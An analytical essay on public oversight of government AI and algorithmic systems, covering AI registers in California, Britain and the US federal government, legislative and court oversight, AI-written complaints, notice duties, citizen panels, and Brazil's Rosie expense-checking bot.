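An AI register, also called an inventory, is an official list of the AI or algorithmic systems that public bodies use. Freedom-of-information laws help only people who know what to ask for. A register is meant to fill that gap by giving claimants and reporters a system's name, purpose and agency to start from.

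Whether this works depends on who has to report, which systems they must report, and who checks the answers. These differ a good deal between California, Britain and the US federal government.

| | California | Britain | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | State agencies, but not the courts, the legislature or the University of California | Central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them | Federal agencies |
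| What counts | Systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Tools that significantly influence a decision affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | AI uses in general, with the high-impact ones labelled, but not sensitive ones or some research |
| Who decides what counts | Each agency | Each organisation, under a central policy | Each agency |
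| Who checks | The state technology department questions agencies that report a system | A central team helps organisations find tools and write the entries | Inspectors general and GAO, from time to time |
| Number listed | 6 in use (2026) | 125 (spring 2026) | 3,611 (2025) |

The totals can't be compared because they count different things. Britain's list includes the supercomputer that produces its weather forecasts, which no Californian agency would have to report. The third row matters most because it shows that in all three places the organisation that uses a system decides whether the public should hear about it.

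Public registers omit some AI systems deliberately. Of the 126 uses of AI that GAO counted at the IRS, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. The remaining 61 match FedScoop's count of IRS uses in the Treasury's public inventory, so the public could see just under half of what GAO could see. There are decent reasons for this, since a detailed account of how the IRS detects fraud would help people commit it. But it also means that the systems most likely to lead to accusations are among the least likely to be listed, which is an argument for auditors who can inspect them in private.

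### How California went from none to six

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems. For the first inventory, the department emailed 204 agencies and got 198 replies. No agency reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

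California claimed that its government used no high-risk AI. Reporters at CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom that covers the state, knew this was unlikely. The state's prisons had used a scoring tool called COMPAS for at least a decade, and its employment department had used fraud-detection software that paused the benefits of 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. When CalMatters asked about the claim for *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*, the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said.

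The second inventory came out in June 2026, and this time three agencies reported six systems in use. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists three that score prisoners or people on parole, two that look for cheating by students, and one that looks for fraud in unemployment claims. The law had not changed, and some of the systems had been running for years, as Johnson points out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. The department attributed the change to its more thorough follow-up, which included interviews with agencies.

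The department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. This kind of check works well for removing systems from the list. Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had initially reported, including one that the finance department used to analyse bills. The interviews could not reveal systems at agencies that had reported nothing, although agencies could add to their answers later.

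In 2026, 171 of the agencies that answered had no high-risk system on the final list, and checking some of them would cost little. Suppose 17 of them should have had one listed. If the technology department picked 20 of the 171 at random and went through their contracts, it would have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. The other agencies would then know they might be checked next, which is how Brazil's lottery put pressure on mayors.

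The wording of the law matters as much as the checking. The law covers a system only if it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces a simple output such as a score. It excludes calculators and compilations of data. Robodebt's averaging used little more than these, so an agency running a similar system could argue that it had nothing to report. The California Department of Technology notes that the law's list of examples also leaves out tax.

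How fraud-detection software is classified depends heavily on who reads the definition. California's employment department now calls its fraud software high-risk, even though staff review all its output. Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) decided that software for detecting loan fraud was not high-impact.

### Britain's records

Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing government algorithms, in November 2021. Its use was voluntary for more than two years, and organisations published very few records. The government began making it compulsory, department by department, in March 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 53 of the 59 records then online had appeared in the previous twelve months, which leaves 6 from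 the voluntary years.

The total rose from 33 in early 2025, when Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was pressing for more, to 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. This is fairly strong evidence that compulsion works better than encouragement, although political pressure and a central team to help with the forms must have contributed.

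The British test is also broader than California's. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, a body should consider whether a tool could materially affect people or have a legal or economic impact on them. Tools that only interact with the public are also in scope, so a chatbot like the IRS's would qualify. Because the standard covers "algorithmic tools" and not just AI, a scheme like Robodebt would be hard to exclude.

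By the end of 2025, government departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified. The Government Digital Service overstates this when it says the records give a full picture of central government services. The commitment to publish covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so any they introduced or noticed later could be missing. It also excluded the public bodies attached to departments. Nobody has independently counted Britain's systems and compared the total with the register, as the Dutch auditors did in the Netherlands.

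### Who reads them

There is very little evidence that ordinary people read registers. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but its account gives no result. It describes the evaluation as an analysis of the published records. Such an analysis can show whether the records are clear, but not whether anyone has opened them.

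Like AI registers, Brazil's audit summaries were on a government website, and they barely affected the vote in towns without a radio station. A register is even less likely to attract readers than those summaries, because most entries report nothing wrong. Readers would have to look through entries on routine systems, such as those for weather forecasts and energy rebates, to find a worrying one.

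The usual defense of public registers is that their main readers are journalists and lawyers, who pass on what matters. California's register gives this some support. CalMatters reported that the first inventory was implausible, and a year later the inventory listed six systems. Nobody can prove that the coverage caused the improvement, but reporters could hardly have challenged the state's answer if the law hadn't required one. CalMatters is now compiling its own inventory of state and local systems.

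Lawyers could also use details that no client would think to ask for. According to its entry, California's unemployment fraud software uses claimants' criminal records and the location of their mobile phones. Another entry covers a score that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Prisoners who score 5, the highest, can't join certain programmes that prepare people for life outside. The prison department says it can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. Without this detail, a prisoner's lawyer might spend months appealing to the wrong office.

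The entries are much less useful for finding out whether a system works, since agencies write them about their own systems. The employment department says it monitors false positives (honest claimants whom the software flags) but gives no figure. It says that if it detected bias, it would analyse it thoroughly. A Robodebt entry in the same style would have said that the system matched tax and benefit records and let people correct mistakes online, but would have left out the legal advice.

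Auditors are the readers who can get past this, because they can compare an agency's inventory with its contracts and files, as the SBA's inspector general did with the Palantir pilot. The inspector general reported the pilot's absence from the SBA's published inventory as a finding; without an inventory, the pilot would have been one small contract among thousands.

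## Legislators and courts

Legislatures and courts have powers that auditors lack. Legislatures can summon officials, cut budgets and change the law, and judges can cancel decisions. If the pessimistic argument is right, these bodies must also be either weak or dependent on an attentive public.

### Why legislators wait for complaints

Before 1984, many political scientists thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise agencies, because it held few systematic investigations. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members of Congress were making a sensible choice. They assumed that members want credit from potential supporters for solving problems.

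Under police-patrol oversight, a committee examines a sample of what agencies do. Most of the sampled actions are harmless, so members get no credit for checking them. The sample also has to be small, so it misses most of the violations that hurt a member's supporters.

Under fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives outsiders the means to complain. They can get information, comment on proposed rules, go to court, or ask the staff in a member's office for help. A group that an agency has seriously harmed will come to the member, who can take credit for fixing the problem. The group, the agency and the courts do much of the work of finding out what happened. McCubbins and Schwartz thought this could serve the public better too. The goals in laws are often so vague that it is hard to say whether an agency has violated them until someone complains about a particular decision.

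Suppose 36 of the 3,611 AI uses in the US federal inventory have a serious fault, and a committee's staff have 1,000 hours a year to look for them. At 20 hours per system, they can examine 50. If they choose at random, they will find about one fault every two years. Now suppose 18 of the faults each lead to a complaint, and people make another 18 complaints that are mistaken. The staff can look into all 36 complaints in 720 hours and find 18 faults.

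This works best for organised groups. A trade association has staff who read proposed rules and know which member of Congress to call. McCubbins and Schwartz expected the objection that alarms favour such groups. They answered that Congress can help others to complain, as it did by funding legal aid for poor people. Robodebt gives this answer some support, since the two former students who brought it down had legal aid lawyers.

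### Faults that set off no alarm

In the example, 18 faults produce no complaint, so spending more staff time on complaints would not uncover them. Many will be faults that the people affected cannot detect, such as a housing model's wrongful refusals. When AI replaces human work without obvious harm, outsiders have even less to complain about. Staff at the Transportation Department raised the alarm before the people who must obey its rules had noticed anything.

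The committee could spend its remaining 280 hours on 14 systems chosen at random. It would probably find nothing in most years, but the random selection, like Brazil's audit lottery, would put some pressure on everyone. Members would earn little credit for such reviews, which is why McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid them.

Complaints can also mislead because they come from only one side. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes an argument by the economist Canice Prendergast that an agency's clients behave like students, who complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high. If an AI system wrongly refuses 500 claims and wrongly approves 500, only the people refused will write to their representative. An official can then reduce complaints by approving more claims, whether or not they are valid.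 *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann 1996) makes the more general point that uneven information from outsiders leads to uneven political control.

### Whether legislators respond

A complaint achieves nothing unless a legislator wants to act on it, and members of the governing party often have little reason to. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2023) reviews research showing that hearings can lower a president's approval ratings. Committees hold more hearings when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress, and they are also busier just after one party has taken full control, when they can investigate the previous administration. So a complaint about software that a president's officials are promoting may have to wait for power to change hands, as the full inquiry into Robodebt did.

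Scholars disagree about how much oversight Congress does. MacDonald (2023) studied transcripts of House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings from 1969 to 2018 and found that the committee's scrutiny of officials fell substantially from the late 1980s. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, examined more than one kind of oversight activity and concluded that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

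Ban and Hill tested whether oversight has any effect by looking at improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These came to $247 billion in 2022. Both parties want fewer of them, and few recipients of an overpayment will complain. When a committee called officials to testify about the problem, their agency's rate of improper payments tended to rise in the first year, probably because the agency was looking harder for mistakes, and usually fell slightly in later years. Across the programmes that had to estimate their rate, the median was 2.2% in 2005 and 2.7% in 2021, despite many hearings, several laws and presidential orders.

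Feinstein found a larger effect, with infractions 18.5% less likely to recur if they had been the subject of a hearing. Both results can be true, because an agency can stop a particular practice once a committee has named it, whereas mistakes spread over millions of payments have many causes. Ban and Hill quote Woodrow Wilson's complaint of 1885 that committees "may command, but they cannot superintend the execution of their commands". A hearing might end a scheme like Robodebt, which rested on one unlawful calculation, but do much less about a model that misjudges a few claims in every hundred.

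### What the British Parliament learned

In Britain the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so its opponents can't control the chamber as they sometimes do in Congress. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, partly avoids this problem because by tradition an opposition MP chairs it. When the committee published *Use of AI in Government* in March 2025, its chair was a Conservative, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, and several members belonged to the governing Labour Party.

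Without waiting for an alarm, the committee drew on a National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, in which 62% said that poor access to good data was a barrier to using AI, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. FutureScot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges* reports that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were obsolete, and that about a third of the 72 riskiest ones had no funding for repairs. The committee also criticised departments for publishing so few transparency records, and wanted an update on this within six months. So governing-party MPs will sometimes endorse criticism of their own government, at least about how it manages its computer systems.

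Ministers also have to answer MPs' written questions. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the technology department kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across government. The minister Ian Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied by describing the transparency records, which don't cover every tool. Eleven days later he answered a question about how many AI tools were in live use across central government, but gave no number because the government had "no single mandated reporting mechanism" that counted every tool.

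That second question also asked what level of human oversight applied to decisions made with AI. Murray replied that all AI projects had access to the department's guidance, but this didn't answer the question, since a team can have access to guidance without reading it. He was clearer about enforcement. The rule on transparency records is government policy, not law, but a team that wants money for a tool covered by the rule must first promise to publish a record. This is a sensible way to enforce the rule, though it may miss tools that need no new budget, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software a department already has.

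Parliament's power to demand answers is therefore limited, largely regardless of party loyalty, because a minister can't report a total that nobody has collected. The American inventory has gaps, but it at least gives members of Congress a number to debate.

Emran Mian, the technology department's most senior official, wrote to the committee in May 2026 about recommendations it had made 14 months earlier. The dates below come from Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of his letter.

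| What the committee wanted | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of what obsolete systems cost, and of the cost of not fixing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| A way to track the money meant for fixing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| An update on closing the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Done by 11 May |
| A better way for government to buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
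| Reporting on digital and AI performance, and digital skills on departmental boards | June 2026 | December 2026 |

Mian blamed the delay on the time it took to find staff and money, and on changes in how government was organised. These are ordinary reasons, and the department said it would still carry out every recommendation. But by the new dates, more than two years would have passed since the committee opened its inquiry in October 2024.

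Mian explained himself, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but faced no consequence for being late. The committee can write again or call him to give evidence, but it can't fine the department or take over the work.

It had more success with transparency records, which nearly quadrupled in number in just over a year. None of the postponed recommendations concerned these records. Departments could publish a record by filling in a form, whereas replacing obsolete computers takes years and a great deal of money. Legislators seem to get results fastest when they ask for something they can count and an agency can produce cheaply.

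### When AI writes the complaints

Fire-alarm oversight also assumes that legislators can tell a real alarm from a false one. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) works out when they can. A legislator can investigate an agency directly, but this is slow. She can ask the agency, but its officials may prefer not to tell her. Or she can listen to a third party, who may want to mislead her. To learn from someone else's report, she needs to know something about that person's motives.

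Organisations have always been able to write misleading letters, but making them look like letters from many unconnected people used to take effort. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI had removed this obstacle, and describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters about gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and used these to train GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, to write similar ones. They then sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 American state legislators, choosing at random who got the students' letters and who got GPT-3's, and counted the replies.

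Legislators answered the AI's letters almost as often as the students', with a difference of 2% overall and none on three of the six subjects. Some legislators said afterwards that they could recognise AI letters because they knew how people in their state wrote. This knowledge is probably less useful now, because current models write far better than GPT-3 and can imitate a local style.

A reply is only rough evidence that a legislator believed the letter, because an office may answer every letter politely. A chatbot can also help a claimant who writes badly explain her problem clearly, and her letter will probably get an answer. But a legislator who can't tell her letter from a thousand invented ones may stop acting on any of them.

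Bayes's rule, which Lupia and McCubbins use in their model, shows how much a pile of letters can lose in value. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a state benefits system is faulty. If it is, there is an 80% chance that she will get 50 letters about it. If it isn't, there is a 2% chance, because somebody would have to organise a false campaign. When 50 letters arrive, the probability of a fault rises to

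(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 82%

If AI makes false campaigns so cheap that the 2% becomes 40%, the same 50 letters raise the probability only to 18%. She would be sensible to investigate at 2% and perhaps to wait at 40%, even if the letters in both cases were identical and all true.

She could recover some of the lost information by checking who the writers are. She could phone five of them, or ask each writer to attach a copy of the agency's decision. Phone conversations and agency decisions would be much harder to fake in bulk. Cameron and Gordon similarly conclude that voters will tend to disregard alarms in elections unless they can check them with almost no effort.

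Agencies already struggle with the volume of messages they receive. In 2017 bots sent the US communications regulator more than eight million comments supporting the repeal of its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. The campaign was easy to detect because more than 90% of the comments were not unique, but a language model could now word each one differently. In October 2026 Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the Transportation Department, said that the department used to get about 10 replies when it asked companies for information or proposals and now gets 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us" (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). Citizens could use the same chatbots to send complaints.

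If each reply takes an hour to read, the work has grown from about a day to about three months. Agencies are therefore considering using AI to read AI-written submissions. The Defense Department has told bidders it may use AI to summarise their proposals and pick out strengths and weaknesses, while officials make the final choice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each public comment as supporting or opposing a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). If the software misreads a complaint, neither the person who wrote it nor the official who reads the summary will find out.

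### Who can sue

Courts can act without public attention, but a case needs a plaintiff. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen to have standing in a U.S. federal court. The injury must be fairly traceable to what the defendant did, and a ruling in the plaintiff's favor must be likely to remedy it.

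A pipeline company that has to spend money because of a new safety rule would have standing to challenge it, but a voter who simply objects to the government's use of Gemini to write the rule would not, because she shares that objection with the public at large. Courts will therefore usually consider AI substitution only when someone injured by the resulting decision cites the use of AI as a reason it was unlawful.

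Even people whom software has wronged can lack standing to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had compared names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims by the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had no standing because no one outside the company had seen the false label. The same test applies to suits against the government, so a claimant may be unable to sue over a false fraud score in a government agency's files until somebody uses it against her.

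### What a judge can see

When someone challenges a federal rule in court, the judge reviews the agency's record, meaning the material it considered and the reasons it gave at the time. The judge strikes the rule down if the agency ignored important evidence, didn't answer significant comments or can't explain its choice rationally. A company challenging a rule that cites an invented study would have an easy argument.

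Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, thinks using AI to read public comments is especially risky. An agency may receive thousands of significant comments on one rule. If its software leaves an important objection out of the summary, the agency won't answer it, and a court could strike the rule down. Staff could check the summary by reading every comment, but then the software would save no time. Ascher suggests testing the software on comments from old rules, which staff have already reviewed by hand, or checking it against a sample of comments that staff consider significant.

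Judges reviewing a rule look for good reasons in the agency's published explanation, so they may have little to object to if an official has read a chatbot's explanation, checked it and adopted it. Former federal officials in SEJ's extract from a Bloomberg report warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, because the law requires reasoned decisions and nobody can fully explain how most current AI systems reach theirs. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can fully explain how a human drafter's brain works either.

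Two old Supreme Court rulings make it difficult to challenge an official's reliance on AI. In 1936 the court heard a complaint that the agriculture secretary had fixed prices at the Kansas City stockyards without considering the evidence. It ruled that "the one who decides must hear", but that competent subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence for him. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said judges should not probe how the secretary had reached his decision. Together, the rulings require an official to consider the evidence but usually stop a plaintiff from questioning him about whether he did. An official who approved a Gemini draft after ten minutes' reading would have the same protection.

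Courts make an exception when a plaintiff has strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a question about citizenship from the census after concluding that the official reason for it was contrived. Emails and testimony had shown that the commerce secretary wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. Prompts could be excellent evidence of bad faith too, for example if an official had typed "write a justification for repealing this rule" before anyone had studied the rule. But a company can't normally sue until a rule is final, and by then the Transportation Department's seven-day limit would have removed most of the prompts.

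### Late, but for everyone

Suing takes time, because somebody has to suffer an injury, find a lawyer and get past the agency's attempts to end the case. Agencies can often end a case by giving the plaintiff what she wants, as Centrelink did when it dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt. Even if the plaintiff wins, the agency can try again, because a court can reject a rule but generally can't write a better one. If AI cuts drafting time from a year to a month, losing in court becomes a much smaller setback for the agency.

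Yet a court ruling can stop a whole system at once. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined personal data from different agencies to pick out people to investigate for possible welfare fraud. Parliament passed the law behind it in 2014, and neither legislators nor voters stopped it over the next six years. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system chose people. The government did not appeal.

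Civil rights groups brought that case. Dutch law let them sue in the public interest without first finding someone the system had wrongly accused. They knew what to challenge because a published law described the system. When an agency buys a scoring tool under an ordinary software contract, no such law describes it, so even groups with the right to sue may not know the tool exists.

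## Proposals for oversight that needs less public attention

Premise 5 is that the intermediaries are weak or themselves depend on public attention. To change this, reformers have proposed notifying the people a system affects, protecting staff who object, convening panels of citizens chosen by lot, and using AI to read the government's records.

### Notice when a system helps to decide

An agency that uses software to reach a decision could say so in its decision letter, give its reasons and explain how to appeal. This would mainly help people trace a harm to its source. Suppose the student's Robodebt notice had read, "We divided your pay for the year by 26 and assumed you earned $750 every fortnight." She would have known at once that this was wrong, and so would any lawyer she showed it to.

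Canada already has such a rule for its federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to tell people in plain language, before a decision, that an automated system will make all or part of it, and to explain afterwards how and why they reached it. The duties depend on the system's impact. The Government of Canada's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, says the strictest level requires a notice at the time of an online application and a link to the criteria for the decision. At the lowest level, a system that only makes recommendations needs no explanation. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says departments must also publish their impact assessments and the findings of peer reviews before they launch a system. Groups like those that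 sued over SyRI could then review these documents before the system harmed anyone.

US agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing, monitoring and offering a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these but must publish the waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with little money may struggle to build such safeguards, including some whose tools matter most to low-income people. An agency can also avoid all seven practices by deciding that a system isn't high-impact, as Small Business Administration managers decided about their fraud pilot.

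Canada and the United States have shown that governments can write such duties down. There is much less evidence on whether claimants read the notices or win more appeals because of them. If AI helps with most letters, most will carry the same sentence, and people may ignore it as they ignore small print.

But a notice, unlike a register, reaches people when they have a reason to read it, and it can work even if only a few of the people the agency has wronged act on it. The reasons in the letter are also more useful than the statement that AI was involved. Caputo suggests that AI could write individual reasons cheaply, for example by telling a disability claimant which jobs the agency thinks she can still do and what evidence would help her appeal. He admits that AI can produce plausible reasons that have little to do with how a system reached its decision. He would therefore require each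 explanation to cite documents in the file, and test the stated reasons against how the system treats similar cases.

Even an honest explanation would not help the housing applicants whom a faulty model refused. A letter might tell one of them that she scored 61 and needed 64. She could check whether the agency had recorded the right number of children, but not whether a sound model would have given her 65. Caputo also proposes that when an update to a model changes its results significantly, the agency should have to announce the change and explain its expected effects. This could require an announcement when approvals fell from 30% to 27%, a change that no applicant could detect.

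### Staff who can see and object

Officials are often the first to notice faults, so the law could protect those who report them and require agencies to keep people in jobs where they would notice problems. Colleen Taylor spotted Robodebt's fault early, but she could only tell the people running the scheme. Officials should have a protected way to report faults outside the agency, to an inspector general or an audit office that can ask for the files.

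The United States is moving in the opposite direction. Caputo notes that a June 2026 executive order put into effect the rule that makes many federal employees easier to dismiss. They also lose the right to appeal a dismissal. The rule includes protections for whistleblowers, but an employee who can't appeal will find it harder to show that she was dismissed because of her report.

A duty to keep people in posts could require staff to decide a quota of cases. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year with software and has staff decide a random 2% of them without seeing the software's answer. At an hour each, those 2,000 claims would need slightly more than one full-time official. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show how often the software and the staff disagree. The quota would also keep a few people in practice who could refuse an unlawful instruction. Kulveit and colleagues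 fear that governments will lose this safeguard.

Without such practice, people who stay in their posts may not be much use as witnesses. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on AI that simply gave them answers. When it later gave them wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Pressure to work quickly adds to the problem, because questioning the software takes longer than accepting its answer.

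Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a system, and to make sure they can override it in practice. Caputo would audit a random sample of reviewers' decisions and look for people who approve recommendations faster than they could read them, or who never disagree. Someone who never disagrees may be reviewing a very accurate system, though. The agency could find out by including 25 recommendations it knows are wrong and correcting those cases afterwards. If a reviewer approves 20 of them, her approval of other recommendations is weak evidence that they were right.

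### Citizens chosen by lot

Most voters have no reason to study how a housing office scores applications, but a panel of 20 might do so if the state paid them. The state could choose them by lottery, as it does for a jury, and give them several weeks, expert help and access to the files. The panel would supply the attention that oversight often lacks, without requiring anything of other voters.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and other defenders of such panels argue that a random group brings together a wider range of experience than elected politicians do. This matters for oversight because the people who know most about politics are disproportionately older, richer and white. A lottery can include people who have spent time in benefits offices, but a small panel would need quotas to make sure it does. If 5% of adults have applied for housing assistance, a panel of 20 drawn at random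 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Similarly, every California county convenes a civil grand jury each year, usually of 19 residents, to examine local government. Courts typically screen applicants and then draw the final members by lot, so the jurors are people who wanted to serve. Officials must answer the jury's findings in writing but can reject its recommendations.

In 2019 France chose 150 people by lottery to propose climate policies. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10. They had followed the issue closely for months but had no power over what the government did with their proposals.

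Critics think this weakness is inherent in the panels. They argue that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties, unions and patients' associations, whose members have something at stake and learn over years to bargain with their rivals. Politicians listen to these groups because the groups will still exist at the next election, while a panel chosen by lot disbands when its work is done.

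The American formula for allocating donated kidneys illustrates the critics' point. Doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for about a decade over how to weigh factors such as age and medical history. Some disliked the final formula, but most could accept it. A randomly chosen panel might have settled on a formula within months, but it would then have disbanded and no longer been there to defend it.

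However, the kidney patients knew that a formula would affect their chances of a transplant. Housing applicants refused by a faulty model don't know that they share a problem, so they have no reason to organise. A panel could help at this earlier stage by examining a system that nobody has complained about and publishing its findings for tenants' groups and legislators to take up. It would then matter less that the panel soon broke up, because others could continue the work.

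### AI that reads the records

The staff of a congressional committee can't read the full record behind every new rule. Caputo proposes a database of major rules and their records that staff could query in ordinary language, using AI. They could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the agency's conclusion would change under different ones. The AI could also learn what each member of Congress cares about and flag rules that might interest them, without waiting for someone to complain. Police-patrol oversight would then take much less work, and both detecting problems and tracing them would be easier. Caputo accepts that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

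AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Schneier and Sanders, describes the same kind of help for citizens. An AI assistant would learn a person's political views, follow every issue on the ballot and ask her when it was unsure what she thought. One day it might vote on her behalf. Such an assistant could presumably also watch government agencies and alert a monitorial citizen to the problems she cares about.

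Because people form political views by learning, discussing and arguing, Schneier and Sanders warn that someone who leaves all that to an AI assistant may come to accept its version of her views as her own. They write that most of these scenarios are too far in the future to predict clearly.

### A robot that read politicians' expenses

Brazilian volunteers have already tried a simpler version. Members of the Chamber of Deputies can claim back spending on meals, fuel and travel, and the claims are public. The government team that processes them receives more than 20,000 a month, according to *Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019). In 2016 three friends raised money from 1,286 people for a project called Operação Serenata de Amor and used it to build Rosie, a program that flagged suspicious claims.

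For *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, Odilla and Veloso (2024) interviewed the people involved about what happened next. In January 2017 volunteers spent five days checking Rosie's findings one by one. They sent the Chamber 587 requests for information about 971 claims, which overwhelmed the understaffed department that checked claims by hand. The Chamber began sending standard replies telling the volunteers to ask the politicians themselves, and in the end the volunteers received 62 answers.

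The volunteers then turned to the federal audit court and the prosecutors. They learned that officials wouldn't open a case unless the loss exceeded 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the procedure, and dubious restaurant bills rarely come to that much.

One of the founders responded by breaking the project's own rules and having Rosie post the suspicious claims on Twitter with the politicians' names. Several deputies replied, and some paid money back. The project said that deputies' spending on meals had fallen by about 10% since Rosie appeared. That is weak evidence of Rosie's effect, since spending could have fallen for other reasons.

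Public interest then faded. Twitter's rules stopped Rosie from tagging politicians, its posts drew few reactions, and the founders moved on to other work. Rosie had almost 40,000 followers, but few commented when it stopped posting in November 2022.

A second Brazilian group, OPS, had people do more of the work. Its volunteers checked receipts and visited the addresses of companies that politicians had paid, and a popular television programme broadcast their findings. By its own count, OPS got politicians to return 6.22 million reais. Its founder told Odilla and Veloso that he left some of the work to citizens so that they would not become spectators. But OPS also struggled to keep an audience, and it needed television to put pressure on politicians.

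*Unlocking AI's potential in anti-corruption* (2025), from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, reports that Rosie's technology worked but its evidence was often insufficient for prosecutors. It contrasts Rosie with Alice, the system Brazil's official auditors use, which reduced losses in audited cases by 30%. Alice alerts officials to problems before they make a final decision on a contract, whereas Rosie's volunteers could only ask questions about money already spent. U4 concludes that such tools work best when institutions build them into their existing work. AI seems to make detection much cheaper without giving anyone new power to correct the problems it finds.

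### The work of sifting alarms

Even official auditors need time to deal with what a monitor finds. Suppose an AI monitor rereads 100,000 benefit decisions, of which 200 are wrong. If it catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 180 real errors and 998 sound decisions, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

Checking the 1,178 alarms at half an hour each would take one official 589 hours, or nearly 15 weeks. The Brazilian Chamber's department couldn't cope with questions about 971 claims. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a system called SALER looks for irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants there treat each alert as a starting point and decide for themselves what it means, according to *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025). SALER can therefore review contracts only as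 fast as officials can judge its alerts.

A second monitor could reduce the work. The table assumes that the two monitors are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently.

| Which decisions an official checks | Errors caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that a single monitor flags | 180 | 998 | 589 |
| Those that both monitors flag | 162 | 10 | 86 |
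| Those that either monitor flags | 198 | 1,986 | 1,092 |

Checking only the decisions that both monitors flag saves about 500 hours compared with using one monitor, but it leaves 18 more people with a wrong decision. Somebody has to choose between these options, and that choice affects claimants as much as the benefit rules do. The savings also depend on the monitors making errors independently. If both misread the same badly scanned payslips, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

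### Who checks the monitor?

The hardest objection to this proposal is that citizens who can't check the government's AI can't check the AI that monitors it either. If housing applicants can't tell that a scoring model is rejecting too many people, they can't tell whether a program that rates the model as fair is reliable. Adding a third system to check the second would raise the same problem. A bad monitor could be worse than none, because it would reassure people who might otherwise have kept asking questions. Ministers used the Australian Ombudsman's mistaken report on Robodebt to give this kind of reassurance.

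A monitor could mislead people even if no one intends it. The AI Frontiers excerpt warns that an AI proxy might lean towards the views of the company that built it, or that someone might hack it. Caputo worries that an agency could design its own explanatory chatbot to stress a proposal's benefits and play down its drawbacks. Brazil's Mara system ranks civil servants by their risk of corruption, but U4 points out that it learned only from people who had been caught. It may therefore focus on agencies with strong inspectors and overlook those where corrupt officials escape notice.

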